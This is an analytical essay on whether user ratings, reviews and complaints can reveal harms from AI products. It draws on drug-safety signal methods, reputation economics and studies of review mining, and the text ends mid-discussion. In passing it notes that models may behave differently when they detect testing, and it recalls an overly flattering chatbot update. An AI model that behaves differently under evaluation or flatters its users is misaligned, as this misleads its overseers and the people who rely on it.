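# Can user ratings and public feedback serve as a safety signal for AI products?

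## Ratings, reviews and complaints, and what a safety signal has to do

People rate chatbots and image generators in app stores, write reviews, press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under single answers, complain to companies and government agencies, and post about bad experiences on social media. Some of this feedback describes harm, such as dangerous advice, a fake nude of a real person, or a child in distress after a long conversation. It can serve as a safety signal only if people can rely on it to find out that a product is hurting someone, and soon enough to act.

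Opinions divide roughly three ways. Some people think reputation makes sellers careful, because a company that expects bad reviews to drive away customers has a reason to prevent the harms that would provoke them. Others think reviews can provide early warning, because someone who reads enough of them will find descriptions of harm before official channels do. Sceptics answer that ratings measure satisfaction, and that a harmful product can satisfy users as well as a safe one. These last two groups can both be right, since the sceptics are mostly talking about star ratings, while those who expect early warning are mostly talking about the text of reviews.

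### Who sees the feedback, and what it is for

A star rating is a score from one to five, or the average score that a store displays. Apple's *About Ratings and Reviews* tells customers to use ratings to learn what others think of an app and decide whether it is right for them. For developers, Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* recommends asking for a rating when people are most likely to feel satisfied, such as just after they complete a task, and allows up to three requests a year. Developers can also reset the average when they release a new version, though the old written reviews stay up. On Google Play, the rating that shoppers see gives more weight to recent scores, according to Google's *View and analyze your app's ratings and reviews*. These practices make sense for shopping, but scores collected when users are satisfied poorly represent the times when a product causes harm.

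A review is text that a user publishes, usually beside a star rating. Anyone can read it, and the developer can reply in public. Apple accepts reviews only from people who have downloaded the app. This rule is a sensible guard against invented experiences, but it makes third-party harm, meaning harm to someone other than the user, harder to report. A woman whose colleague uses an app to make a fake nude from her photograph would have to download the app herself before she could warn anyone on its page.

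Google also sorts English-language reviews by topic, so that developers can see what is raising or lowering their rating. The common topics are design, privacy, profile (signing up and logging in), resource usage, speed, stability, uninstalls, updates and usability. Harm is not on the list, so a parent's review of a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to stop eating might end up under "uninstalls" if the parent mentioned deleting the app.

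In-product feedback is the thumbs-up, thumbs-down or flag that a user gives inside the product, and only the maker sees it. Makers use it to study and train their models. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user presses either thumb, the entire conversation may be used for training, even if the user has opted out. Users also report dangerous answers with the thumbs-down button. In ChatGPT, they press it, open a list of issues and pick "Safety or Legal concern", according to OpenAI. A thumbs-down alone could therefore mean that an answer was too long or that it gave the wrong dose of a medicine. The maker can tell which only if the user also picked an issue from the list or if someone reads the conversation.

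That conversation is better evidence than most reviews contain, since it preserves what the system produced. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company, which makes the chatbot Claude, stores the whole conversation for up to five years but detaches it from the user's identity before use and does not combine it with that person's other chats. This protects privacy, but it probably also means that if a harm built up over weeks of separate conversations, an analyst would see only disconnected parts of it.

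Google wants developers to use user reports for safety. Its *AI-Generated Content* policy requires generative AI apps to let users flag offensive material without leaving the app. *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Aquino, 2026) is a post for Android developers, mainly about nonconsensual sexual images. It goes a little further than the policy and urges developers to treat user feedback and failed prompts as signals for adjusting an app's guardrails.

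A complaint sent to a company by email or web form stays with the company unless someone releases it. In the United States, people can also complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency that keeps complaints in a database called Consumer Sentinel. Law enforcement bodies can apply for access, while the public sees aggregate figures. A spokesperson told the news site FedScoop for *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* that the FTC does not respond to each complaint but uses them to decide where to investigate and to inform consumers about fraud trends. FedScoop obtained complaints about AI companies from the database but could not verify them. They range from a subscriber angry about usage limits to a bereaved parent describing a grotesque exchange with ChatGPT after a son's funeral.

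California has a more specialised channel. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page from Cal OES, the governor's emergency services office, links to a portal where members of the public and developers can confidentially report "critical safety incidents" involving frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Reports from companies and their employees are closed to public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), but from 2027 Cal OES is due to produce a report on the incidents it receives.

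That leaves public posts on sites such as Reddit and X, which anyone can read but which weren't designed for reporting faults in AI systems. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) note that these sites have no dedicated way to analyse many reports together, and that the problems people raise there tend to be those that make good posts. Posts about an undramatic fault that affects a small group may never spread. Dai and colleagues propose purpose-built systems where people report their experiences with a particular AI product, and an administrator pools the reports and acts on patterns. They know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI.

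### What makes feedback a safety signal

Drug safety has a well-developed definition of a signal. *Practical Aspects of Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (2010), published by CIOMS, a Geneva-based council of medical science organisations, defines it as information that suggests a new, possibly causal link between a treatment and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and that is "judged to be of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action". This standard is deliberately lower than proof, since a signal only has to justify checking further.

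A safety signal for an AI product is information that changes the estimated chance that the product is causing harm, and that arrives early enough to act on. A number that would be the same whether or not the product was harming people is not a safety signal, however many people contributed to it.

*Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, written by German, Lee and colleagues for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, defines several standard ways to grade a source of signals, and three matter most here. Let A be the number of real harms the feedback reveals, B the number of false alarms, and C the number of real harms it misses.

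- Sensitivity is A / (A + C), the share of real harms that the feedback reveals.
- Precision is A / (A + B), the share of alarms that turn out to be real harms. (German and colleagues call it "predictive value positive".)
- Timeliness is the speed with which information moves from one step to the next, above all from the harm to somebody who can respond.

These requirements conflict. A company that investigates every review containing the word "dangerous" will find more real cases than one that waits for a doctor's letter, but it will also spend a lot of time on complaints about minor problems such as battery drain. German and colleagues warn that precision may fall as sensitivity rises, and that false alarms take up investigators' time and cause needless worry. How quickly a company needs the signal depends on the harm. A faulty update that reaches every user overnight requires a response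 within days. If a companion app slowly draws people away from their friends, the company has more time to respond, but there is no obvious date from which to measure a delay.

German and colleagues use "sensitivity" for detecting outbreaks as well as single cases, and a system can be good at one and bad at the other. If feedback misses nearly every injured user but the few who do report all describe the same fault, the maker can still find the fault and fix it for everybody. For an AI product that runs as one model for millions of people, that may be more useful than detecting each case.

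### From a harm to a report

Between a harm and a response lies a chain of steps. The harm happens, someone notices it, traces it to the product and reports it; then the report has to stay visible, and somebody has to act on it. German and colleagues describe much the same sequence for disease, where a case has to come to the attention of a clinic or laboratory, receive the right diagnosis and get reported. The steps up to the report multiply:

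**Expected reports = users × harm rate × share who notice × share who trace it to the product × share who report**

Each share applies only to the people left over from the step before. The figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Invented figure | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Use the product | – | 10,000,000 |
| Suffer harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Notice it | half | 500 |
| Trace it to the product | half | 250 |
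| Report it | 2% | 5 |

If a thousand people are harmed and five reports appear, the sensitivity is 0.5%. None of the assumptions behind that figure looks unreasonable. For some harms, it might even be generous to assume that half of the victims notice and that half of those work out the cause.

Because the rates at each step multiply, a zero at any step makes the final count zero. A bigger report button achieves nothing if nobody can notice the harm. Where people do notice, the reporting step has the most room for improvement. Raising its rate from 2% to 20% would produce 50 reports from the same thousand injuries.

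The chain also makes it risky to infer the amount of harm from the number of reports. Five reports could come from 1,000 injured people if one in 200 reports, or from 50 if one in ten does. A change in the count is ambiguous too. Suppose a newspaper explains the problem, and every victim who has noticed the harm now traces it to the product. Reports double to ten, although the product is no more harmful than before. German and colleagues call such effects artefacts and advise investigators to look for them early. People who report may also differ from those who don't (selection bias), so the five may not be typical of everyone injured.

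Small products may also get no reports by chance, so silence about a niche app is very weak evidence that it is safe. If a product gets an average of five reports and they arrive independently, the chance of getting none is under 1%. If the same product had one million users, the expected number would drop to half a report, and the chance of getting none would be about 61%, even with a hundred people harmed.

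### The average score and the individual report

If all five reports go to the app store as one-star reviews, and the product already has 100,000 reviews averaging 4.7, the average falls by about 0.0002 stars, to 4.6998. That change is too small for a store to display or a shopper to care about. If individual scores typically vary by about 0.8 stars, the average of 100,000 of them varies randomly by around 0.0025 stars, more than ten times the drop.

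Weighting recent scores more heavily, as Google does, helps only a little. If the displayed figure used only the latest 5,000 ratings (another invented number), the five reviews would lower it by less than 0.004. Fuller reporting would not help much either. If all 1,000 injured people had left one star, the average over all reviews would have dropped to 4.66, which a store that shows one decimal place would still display as 4.7. The average measures raters' overall satisfaction, which one injury per ten thousand users barely changes.

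Reading reviews individually can reveal a problem regardless of the average rating. If five reviews described the same wrong dose from the same chatbot, a careful reader could notice the pattern on the day the fifth appeared. The star ratings matter little for this purpose. A harm report is any feedback whose text describes harm, and a user who likes the app might include one in a five-star review that also mentions how helpful the app usually is.

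If a keyword search through the 100,000 reviews picks out 50, including the five real reports, its precision is 10%, and someone has to spend an afternoon going through the other 45, some of which may be fake. The reader then has to decide whether five reports point to a problem with the product. Dai and colleagues argue that one person's bad experience does not by itself imply a fault in the system, but that an accumulation of similar ones might. They give the example of the US reporting system for vaccine side effects, where an event causes alarm when it turns up more often than its normal rate. For a chatbot, the significance of five reports therefore depends heavily on how unusual the harm is. Hardly anyone takes a tenfold overdose of a common drug on a whim, so five such reports naming one chatbot would be alarming. But if five users out of ten million reported feeling low, that would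 be expected even if the chatbot had no effect.

The example also simplifies matters by putting all five reports in one place. In practice, each might go to a different one of the App Store, Google Play, the thumbs-down button, the FTC and Reddit, so nobody would see a pattern.

### Slow answers and wrong answers

The shares in the chain vary with the kind of fault, and economists have a distinction that applies here. An experience good is one whose quality buyers can judge after using it. A chatbot's speed can be judged this way. Anyone who waits half a minute for each reply notices the delay, knows what caused it and can say so in a review, so the next shopper learns something true.

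A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, using the example of an appendix removal. The patient cannot tell whether the operation was necessary without further, costly information. Medical advice from a chatbot is also a credence good. A user might ask about a persistent cough and get a warm, clear and mistaken assurance that it needs no doctor. If the app asks for a rating just after the task is completed, as Apple recommends, the relieved user will reasonably give it five stars. A doctor may find something serious months later, but even then the patient has to remember the conversation and work out whether going sooner would have made a difference before having anything to report.

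Most AI products are both experience goods and credence goods. Users can judge a chatbot's speed by using it, but they can't judge its medical advice that way, and they have only one star rating to cover both. Checking the advice can move the boundary between the two kinds of good. Someone who takes the chatbot's answer to a pharmacist before acting on it can discover an error that same afternoon, though a person who did that every time would have little use for the chatbot.

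## The case that reputation makes sellers careful

Sellers usually know more about their products than buyers do. Advocates of reputation systems think ratings and reviews have narrowed this gap enough to replace much of what regulators do. They developed the argument mostly for taxis, spare rooms and used cars.

### Lemons, and how reviews help

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how unequal knowledge can ruin a market even when good products exist and people want to buy them. His main example was used cars, where bad ones are called lemons. To illustrate with invented prices, suppose half the used cars for sale are good and half are lemons. Buyers would pay $10,000 for a good car and $4,000 for a lemon, while owners would accept $8,000 for a good car and $3,000 for a lemon. If buyers could tell the cars apart, every car would sell. Since they can't, they offer at most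 the average value, $7,000, and the owners of good cars refuse. That leaves only lemons, and buyers who understand this will pay no more than $4,000.

The problem gets worse when there are many grades of quality. In Akerlof's example, the values of cars to their owners are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value each car at 1.5 times what it is worth to its owner. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. Those cars average 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so nobody pays 1. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold.

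Suppose buyers in the first town had reviews that identified a car correctly 80% of the time. Four out of five cars with a good review would be good, so a buyer would pay up to 0.8 × $10,000 + 0.2 × $4,000 = $8,800. That is enough to bring most of the good cars back. Any accuracy above two-thirds would be enough, so reviews can restore a market without being especially reliable. But one in five buyers of a well-reviewed car would still get a lemon. That error rate is tolerable in a used-car market but would be alarming in an app that calculates insulin doses.

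Akerlof thought several institutions could counteract the problem, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand gives unhappy customers what he called "a means of retaliation", since they can stop buying from it. Reviews extend this power by letting one unhappy customer warn thousands of others.

### Ratings in place of rules

Thierer, Koopman and colleagues (2016), in *How the Internet, the Sharing Economy, and Reputational Feedback Mechanisms*, argue that somebody can make money by solving every information problem. Platforms such as eBay, Uber and Airbnb did this partly with ratings. At the time, Lyft drivers whose average rating fell below 4.6 stars risked losing access to the ride-hailing app. Ratings also draw on what every customer knows, not only on what a regulator's staff can collect. Official rules can also cause harm, since established firms often turn them against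 competitors. Thierer and colleagues blame taxi permits, called medallions, for keeping rivals out and giving existing firms little reason to improve. They conclude that unequal information is no longer a legitimate reason for governments to intervene.

The best figure in their article comes from Airbnb, which paid 700 claims from hosts in 2013, when it had about six million guests, a rate of roughly 0.01%. That record is impressive, but this kind of harm is easy to detect. Hosts who come home to a wrecked kitchen know what happened and who was staying there, and Airbnb's $1 million damage policy gives them a good reason to report it. Airbnb also had safeguards besides ratings. It used an algorithm to score the trustworthiness of each reservation, and about 80 people, some of them former government investigators, reviewed suspicious activity.

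The economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok went further in a 2015 essay for Cato Unbound, the libertarian Cato Institute's online magazine. They suggested that the age of asymmetric information might be over, and that much economic regulation addresses problems that have largely disappeared. Americans bought 40.5 million used cars in 2012 and 14.5 million new ones, which would be unlikely if most used cars were lemons. Mutual ratings supported millions of dollars of trade even on Silk Road, an online market for illegal goods, where customers had little prospect of suing a dishonest dealer.

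However, used cars are an awkward example for anyone who wants to do without rules. Cowen and Tabarrok call the odometer reading the most important piece of information about a particular car, and they credit a 1986 law with making it more trustworthy by requiring sellers to record it whenever a car changes hands. They accept the point in *Symmetric Information Won't Be Perfect* (2015), their reply to critics in Cato Unbound, and say they prefer regulation that helps people choose to regulation that prevents choices. For medicines, they would like the US Food and Drug Administration to act more like the magazine *Consumer Reports*, which rates products without banning them. An equivalent for AI might be to require companies to publish test results and serious incidents, and let customers decide how to respond.

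In the same reply, Cowen and Tabarrok concede that people manipulate reviews and that some products develop visible problems only late in their lives. They still expect three steps forward for every step back, and they argue that if gaming had made reviews useless, people would have stopped using them. Continued use shows that reviews are useful for something, but not necessarily for judging safety. Diners could sensibly keep using reviews that predict how much they will enjoy the food, even if those reviews didn't indicate whether the restaurant stored it at a safe temperature.

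Thierer and colleagues also admit that no rating system can fully prevent manipulation. They would keep private insurance, contracts and product liability law to deal with accidents and bad behaviour. These are sensible backstops, but most of them share a weakness with reviews, because someone who never learns that a chatbot's advice caused an injury won't report it in a review or sue over it.

The economist Jeff Ely raised a different objection in Cato Unbound's *Let's Hope Not* (2015), that better information need not be more equally shared. This seems especially true of AI. Users see their own conversations and whatever other people post, while the maker can study millions of conversations. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that the most informative evidence about advanced models is often available only to the companies that built them.

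### When honesty pays

A short calculation shows when reputation alone can keep a seller honest. An honest seller earns a profit of p in each period. Cutting corners, perhaps by skipping a round of safety tests, adds g. Customers find out with probability d per period, and if they do, the seller loses all later profit. A dollar of profit in the next period is worth δ dollars now, where δ is less than one, partly because the firm may not last that long.

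For an honest seller, all future profits from the next period onwards are worth δp + δ²p + δ³p + …, which adds up to δp/(1 − δ). Cutting corners once brings in g for certain but puts that whole sum at risk with probability d. Honesty therefore pays if g is at most d × δp/(1 − δ). Dividing both sides by p gives:

**g/p ≤ δd/(1 − δ)**

The same limit applies to a seller who plans to cut corners in every period until customers find out. That plan is worth (p + g)/(1 − δ(1 − d)), while permanent honesty is worth p/(1 − δ), and comparing the two gives the same inequality.

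The table gives the largest temptation that reputation can overcome, as a multiple of one period's honest profit. The first column of results is for a firm that expects to last a long time, and the second is for one that cares much less about its future.

| Chance of discovery per period (d) | Limit when δ = 0.9 | Limit when δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

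If cheating is certain to be discovered, the long-lived firm will stay honest even when cheating would earn it an extra eight times its normal profit for one period. If the chance of discovery is 1%, it will skip the safety tests to save a tenth of one period's profit. The argument for reputation depends mainly on this chance, d. It is close to one when a chatbot becomes slow, because every user notices, but it could be tiny when the chatbot wrongly tells people that a persistent cough needs no doctor.

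The reasoning behind the inequality goes back to Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), which found that a firm keeps its promises only if its prices are far enough above its costs for the loss of future sales to outweigh the gain from cheating. A firm that barely breaks even has little to lose, and so does a developer who can delete a disgraced app, republish it under a new name and keep much of the later profit. MacLeod's survey of research on how people enforce agreements also found that how efficient such mechanisms are depends heavily on the kind of good.

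Advocates of reputation rightly reply that a seller may be caught even if hardly any victims report. In the earlier example, a thousand injuries were almost certain to produce at least one report. If a single credible report were enough to ruin the company, d would be close to 1. But a handful of reports would hardly move the app's average rating, so somebody would have to read them, believe them and publicize them. In practice, d depends on journalists, researchers and officials at least as much as on the customers who write reviews.

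### What a star is worth

The inequality assumes the best case for reputation, in which every seller who is found out loses all later profit. Michael Luca, an economist then at Harvard Business School, measured how ratings affect restaurants' revenue in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011). Good restaurants tend to have both high ratings and plenty of customers, so a simple comparison could not show whether the ratings themselves brought people in. Luca instead made use of the way the review site Yelp rounded average ratings to the nearest half star. A restaurant averaging 3.24 appeared with three stars, while one averaging 3.25 appeared with three and a half (The Harvard Crimson, 2011). Restaurants just above and just below such a cut-off are practically identical, so a jump in revenue there must come from the displayed stars.

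Luca combined Yelp ratings with Washington State revenue data for Seattle restaurants from 2003 to 2009 and found that an extra star raised revenue by 5 to 9 percent. This is strong evidence that customers respond to ratings, which gives restaurants a reason to care about whatever affects their ratings, but it doesn't show that restaurants became safer. Luca also found that customers responded more when changes in quality were easier to see, which suggests that the incentive is weakest for hidden faults.

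Putting the larger figure into the inequality gives a rough idea of how much the incentive weakens. If discovery costs the long-lived firm 9% of its later profit instead of all of it, the limit for a single lapse falls from 9 to 0.81 when discovery is certain, and from 0.09 to about 0.008 when d is 0.01. The true penalty could be larger, because profit may fall by much more than revenue when a half-empty restaurant still pays the same rent, and because a poisoning scandal would presumably lower a rating by more than one star.

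Ratings had no effect on the revenue of chain restaurants. Customers already know what to expect from a chain, so they learn little from a stranger's opinion of one branch. Chains lost market share as Yelp spread, probably because diners could now find out about independent restaurants they would once have considered risky.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are more like restaurant chains than an unknown bistro. Most people who download ChatGPT have already heard of it from friends, colleagues or the news, so a half-star difference in its app store rating probably matters little to them. If so, ratings put the least pressure on the products with the most users. Famous brands have more to lose from a scandal, but mainly through news coverage and lawsuits. Ratings should matter more to obscure apps, such as a new AI companion or symptom checker. But many developers of such apps may not expect to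 be in business for long, and the table shows that reputation can do little to restrain a seller with a low δ.

The comparison with restaurants is loose, because someone who uses a chatbot every day learns far more about it than a traveller learns about a restaurant from one burger, and can switch to a rival in a minute. This protects users well against faults that daily use reveals. It does nothing for a woman whose colleague uses an app to make a fake nude of her, because she was never the app's customer and can't respond by leaving it.

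### Releasing AI products to learn from them

AI developers make a version of this argument that is more about learning than punishment. OpenAI initially held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it was worried about malicious uses. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI explains that it now sees AI progress as continuous, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Under this approach, which it calls iterative deployment, each release shows how people use and misuse a model and gives society time to adapt before a more powerful one arrives.

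The best evidence for this view is that testers fail to anticipate some dangers. After two years of giving developers access to its models, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. A government laboratory would have the same problem, since it can only test for dangers that somebody has thought of. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Official approval takes time too, and meanwhile people go without a useful product, or the maker replaces the version being tested. A fair comparison would therefore weigh the harms that user reviews miss against those that official testing misses, plus the harm caused by waiting.

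Before releasing a model, companies can now apply some of what they have learned from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for previewing a new model's behavior by giving it conversations from real users, with identifying details removed. According to The Decoder, the method predicted 92% of error trends in tests with GPT-5 models. This supports the claim that real use is informative, but it weakens the case for learning about each new model by releasing it. The method also relies on the conversations themselves, which reveal problems that no user noticed or rated.

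A company that learns about a harm still needs a reason to fix it. Reputation is supposed to provide that reason, but it can do so only if people outside the company also find out. A company that privately discovers a costly fault faces the same inequality as any other seller, with d as the chance that the public discovers the fault too.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues against waiting until the harms of AI are fully understood. If regulators can learn about harms only by watching people use AI, they learn nothing by delaying its adoption. Faster adoption brings the benefits sooner and reveals the harms sooner, so regulators can react. Gans finds that the case is stronger if society can reverse its adoption of AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also model a society that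 learns about the risks over time, but they find that it should adopt the technology gradually at first and speed up later. They add that unregulated firms will not adopt it at the right pace if other people bear part of the damage.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether using a product reveals its harms and whether anyone can undo them. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to its GPT-4o chatbot model within days of releasing it, but nobody can withdraw a fake nude that has already spread around a school. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans accepts that the consequences of AI will probably be hard to reverse and recommends small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

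Small experiments can easily miss harm if they rely on users to report it. At the invented rates used earlier, a developer who wanted a 95% chance of even one report would need about six million users, of whom 600 would be injured. A small trial is therefore much more useful if the developer actively looks for harm, for instance by following up with a sample of users a month later.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objects that lessons from one model may not apply to the next, because precautions that worked before can stop working or no longer match the new threats. He adds that a company that waits for visible harm while AI improves exponentially will respond too late. OpenAI accepts that the risks of some future models may outweigh their benefits, and says it might then test them in secure settings or release them only to trusted users. Such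 a release would produce few public reviews, so outsiders would have to rely largely on the company's account of what went wrong.

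## The case for reading reviews as early warnings

Epidemiologists and text-mining researchers have tried to use reviews as early warnings, mostly by searching the text and ignoring the star ratings. *Detecting reports of unsafe foods in consumer product reviews* (Maharana, Cai and colleagues, 2019) matched Amazon food reviews to official recalls and found that five stars was the most common rating for both recalled foods and other foods.

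### How New York searched Yelp

While investigating a restaurant outbreak, officials at New York City's health department noticed that customers had described their illnesses on Yelp without telling the department. The department then set up a pilot with Yelp and Columbia University, which Harrison, Jorder and colleagues (2014) describe in *Using Online Reviews by Restaurant Patrons to Identify Unreported Cases*. The same approach would work for a chatbot, and researchers have begun to use a similar one on reviews of AI apps.

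Yelp supplied a weekly feed of its New York restaurant reviews. Software scored each review from 0 to 1 on three criteria: whether words such as "vomit" or "food poisoning" appeared in a context that suggested illness, whether at least two people fell ill, and whether the symptoms began ten or more hours after the meal. An epidemiologist read every review whose three scores averaged at least 0.5. This check was essential because 44% of those reviews did not describe food poisoning. A typical false alarm was "I didn't get sick at all after my meal".

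Staff also looked for restaurants with several recent illnesses reported in one week, since a group of reports could justify an inquiry even if each reviewer had been ill alone. They used Yelp's private messages to ask reviewers for a telephone interview. They counted a case as an outbreak only if it involved people from different households who fell ill at about the same time and had shared no other suspicious meal.

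| Stage, July 2012 to March 2013 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviews in the feed | about 294,000 |
| Reviews that the software flagged | 893 |
| Consistent with food poisoning | 499 |
| Recent, or with no date for the meal | 468 |
| Worth investigating further | 129 |
| Reviewers who gave an interview | 27 |
| Outbreaks | 3 |

Of the reviews the software flagged, 56% described food poisoning, but only about one in 300 led to the discovery of an outbreak. The effort still seems worthwhile, since the epidemiologist had to read only about 23 reviews a week, although Harrison and colleagues warn that the programming, interviews and inspections took considerable resources.

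The department had not known about any of the three outbreaks, which made 16 people ill. Inspectors found several food-handling violations at each restaurant, though no laboratory identified the germs responsible. In one case, an inspector had already made a routine visit two days after the meal. The reviews appeared two to five days after the meals, but across the project the department typically took another eight days to contact a reviewer, so much of the delay came after people had reported the problem.

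New Yorkers can also report food poisoning through 311, the city's non-emergency service, which received about 3,000 such complaints a year. Only 15 of the 468 recent illnesses described on Yelp were also reported to 311. The CDC's *This restaurant made me sick!* concludes that different groups of people probably use the two systems, so Yelp added reports the city would otherwise have missed.

By May 2017 the project had found 8,523 complaints and ten outbreaks, according to Science News Explores' *Computers mine online reviews for signs of food poisoning*. Mary Bassett, the city's health commissioner, said in Columbia Magazine's *Yelp if You've Got Food Poisoning* that this was nearly 45% more complaints than the city usually received, and that the incidents might otherwise have gone unreported.

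But Yelp complaints were less productive than 311 complaints. Yelp revealed one outbreak for about every 850 complaints, while about 1% of 311 complaints, or nearly 150 over the same period, were connected with an outbreak. Several of those may have concerned the same outbreak, but 311 would have found as few outbreaks as Yelp only if each had drawn about 15 complaints. Yelp was useful alongside the official channel but would have been a poor replacement for it.

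Reports can accumulate very quickly when many people fall ill at once. *A Platform for Crowdsourced Foodborne Illness Surveillance* (Quade and Nsoesie, 2017) describes the reports made to Iwaspoisoned.com, a website for reporting food poisoning, when customers fell ill at a Chipotle restaurant in Simi Valley, California. The site received three reports on 21 August 2015, six the next day and 37 the day after, all before the local health department announced anything. Quade and Nsoesie chose this case to illustrate what such a site can do, so it doesn't show how many other clusters of reports were false alarms.

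### Comparing an app with its rivals

Drug regulators have a standard way to check whether reports of a side effect are unusually common. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares one product's share of reports about a particular harm with the share for other products:

**PRR = (A / (A + B)) / (C / (C + D))**

The letters have new meanings here. For app reviews, they would be:

- A: reviews of the app that report the harm
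- B: all other reviews of the app
- C: reviews of similar apps that report the same harm
- D: all other reviews of those similar apps

Suppose 40 of a chatbot's 2,000 reviews describe dangerous medical advice, compared with 100 of the 100,000 reviews of similar apps (these numbers are invented). Then A is 40, B is 1,960, C is 100 and D is 99,900. The chatbot's share is 2%, the similar apps' share is 0.1%, and the ratio is 20.

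One common rule treats a ratio as worth examining if it is at least 2, rests on at least three reports and passes a statistical test for chance, according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review by drug-safety researchers. Another rule requires at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. Here the interval runs from about 14 to 29, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The minimum number of reports matters because a single report among 50 reviews would also give a ratio of 20.

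The ratio has a good record with medicines. *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) describes how the European Medicines Agency (EMA) applied it to old reports to see whether it would have picked up side effects sooner than regulators did. Of 405 important side effects that regulators added to official drug information between 2003 and 2007, the ratio flagged 54% earlier, by almost two and a half years on average. It missed 27% altogether. It also produced 1,561 alerts that somebody would have had to assess, or about seven for each side effect it caught early, which seems worthwhile for two years' warning of a serious drug reaction.

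However, a high ratio is only a reason to start an inquiry. It compares shares of reviews, so it can't show how many users came to harm or what caused it. A companion app that attracts lonely people will probably get more reviews mentioning suicidal thoughts than a spreadsheet assistant, even if it helps them. The ratio also depends on reviews that have nothing to do with harm. If the chatbot's developer got 8,000 more positive reviews by prompting satisfied users, the 40 reports would be 0.4% of the total, and the ratio would fall from 20 to 4 even though the advice hadn't changed.

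A shared fault may be a bigger problem for AI. If every companion app encourages the same unhealthy attachment, each will have a similar share of complaints about it, and the ratio will be close to 1 for all of them. Many apps run on the same few models, so a fault in one model could affect much of the comparison group. An analyst could partly correct for this by also comparing the apps with a wider group, or with their own reviews from before the latest model arrived.

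### Warnings before a recall

Product recalls have dates, so researchers can test whether reviews warned of a hazard before the recall. In *Identifying Leading Indicators of Product Recalls from Online Reviews*, Bhat and Culotta (2017) looked for reports of hazards in Amazon reviews of baby products. Such reports are too rare to collect enough examples by reading reviews at random. Bhat and Culotta instead used 2,010 complaints to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household products, as examples of hazards, and took their examples of harmless reviews from Amazon.

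The simplest version of Bhat and Culotta's program treated "crib" and "Pampers" as signs of danger, because cribs and diapers were much more common in the complaints than in the reviews. They corrected this by giving more weight to phrases such as "very dangerous", which better identified hazardous reviews on Amazon itself. In a test on 448 hand-labelled reviews, about 86% of those the improved program flagged were hazardous, and it found about 83% of all the hazardous ones. Simple keyword searches can do much worse. In an earlier study of toys that Bhat and Culotta cite, only 16 of the 100 top-ranked reviews mentioned an injury.

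Star ratings had some use in choosing training examples. The program worked best when its harmless examples came only from five-star reviews, which seldom describe hazards. But any five-star review that did report harm would have trained the program to overlook similar reports.

Bhat and Culotta then ran the program on reviews of 86 recalled products. For 45% of them, it flagged at least one review from before the recall. Some of these reviews were clearly relevant, such as a complaint about a stroller's front wheel assembly that preceded a recall for the same fault. But the test didn't include products that were never recalled, so it is hard to judge the 45% figure. The products averaged 85 reviews each. If half of those came before the recall, a program that wrongly flagged one harmless review in a hundred would raise a false alarm about roughly a third of safe products. One flagged review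 is therefore weak evidence, but several that describe the same fault are much stronger evidence.

Maharana and colleagues studied about 1.3 million Amazon food reviews, of which only 0.4% were for foods in the recall records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They paid online workers to classify 6,000 reviews containing words such as "sick" or "rotten", and only 352 of those implied that the food had made someone ill or was mislabeled. Their best program, which used the language model BERT, found 71% of such reviews (its sensitivity), and 78% of the reviews it flagged were correct (its precision). The workers often disagreed about which reviews belonged in this category, so some of the program's errors may reflect ambiguity in the text.

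More than 20,000 reviews contained words similar to those in FDA recall notices, and most were for foods that had not been recalled. Maharana and colleagues suggest that many more products may have deserved a recall or an investigation. But only 6% of the reviews in their labelled sample described unsafe food. If the same share of the 20,000 did, about 1,200 would be real reports, which is still a lot of unexamined complaints.

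The paper reports that predicting a recall was harder than recognising an unsafe review, a more cautious claim than the title of Boston University's announcement, *AI Can Predict Product Recalls from Customer Reviews* (2019). Recalls often concern one contaminated batch, so most people who buy the product have nothing to report. An AI app could have a similar problem if a fault affected only one version or one language.

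### Dirty kitchens in Seattle

The best-known claim about reviews and safety did not hold up when it was re-examined. *Where Not to Eat?* (Kang, Kuznetsova, Luca and Choi, 2013) reported that the words in Yelp reviews could identify unhygienic Seattle restaurants with more than 80% accuracy, better than the restaurants' past inspection results could. *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?* (Altenburger and Ho, 2019) used the original data and code and found that the result depended on which inspections the study had included.

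The original analysis used only 612 of about 13,000 inspections. It compared the 306 worst, which had more than 50 penalty points, with 306 that had none. It left out everything in between, which was 63% of the data. Altenburger and Ho compare this to telling straight-A students from dropouts while ignoring everyone else. A health department also has to make decisions about the restaurants in the middle.

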